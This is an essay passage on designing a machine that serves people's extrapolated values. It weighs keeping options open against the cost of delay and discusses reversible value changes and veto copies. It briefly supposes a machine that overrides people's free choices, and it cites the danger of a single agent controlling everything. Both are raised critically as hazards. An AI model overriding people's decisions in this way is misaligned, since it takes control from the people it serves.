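### Keeping several outcomes open

In 2008, Yudkowsky advised keeping acceptable options open when an extrapolation could reach several outcomes. If Ana might come to favour either forest or farmland, the machine would avoid ruling out either. People could decide later, with more information and without having been pushed.

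However, waiting loses some of the value at stake. Suppose that the plan people would eventually choose is worth 100, and that keeping both plans possible loses 1 per cent of the remaining value each year. If the wrong plan is worth nothing, tossing a coin now is worth 50 on average, so waiting is better if people will decide correctly within 68 years. If the wrong plan is worth 80, the coin toss is worth 90, and waiting is better only if they will decide correctly within ten years. A stronger case that any member will do therefore weakens the case for accepting this loss to keep several available.

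Following the advice also rules out outcomes that require an early commitment. Some options will be lost whatever the machine does, because people die and species disappear during the deliberation. The machine also needs at least a rough idea of what people might conclude after reflection to know which options it must protect. It could protect many options without knowing this, but not all of them, since a forest and a city can't occupy the same land.

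### Leaving people able to revise

A more modest aim is to leave people in a position to correct whatever happens next. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill recommends something like this for society as a whole. He would work towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, rather than aim at one narrow picture of the best. Carlsmith thinks much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent who controls everything and pursues one goal to the limit. People with different values live together now partly because laws and a balance of power stop any of them from doing this, so their coexistence doesn't depend on what each would do as dictator.

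Readers of the May 2026 reply discussed a scheme for making changes to one person's values reversible. Ana tries out a change for a while, then the machine restores her earlier self, who reads a record of the trial and decides whether to make the change permanent. A short trial would catch a change with an obvious bad effect, but not slow drift. If each change preserves 99 per cent of what she cared about just before it, she might reasonably accept every one, but only 37 per cent would be left after a hundred changes and less than 1 per cent after five hundred.

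To prevent this, Ana could keep a copy of her original self and give it a veto over major changes. But the copy might block improvements it couldn't yet appreciate, as a Roman's copy might have blocked the abolition of slavery. If a good enough argument could override the veto, a later Ana who was much cleverer and no longer kind might persuade the copy to accept any change.

Allowing revision also means giving up any assurance about where people will end up. They could choose something worse, or let one faction take the freedom to choose away from the rest, and a machine that prevented every such choice would be making the decision for them. The fact that people reached a result freely also doesn't show that it is a member, since they might have reached it through tiredness, fashion or the order in which they heard the arguments.
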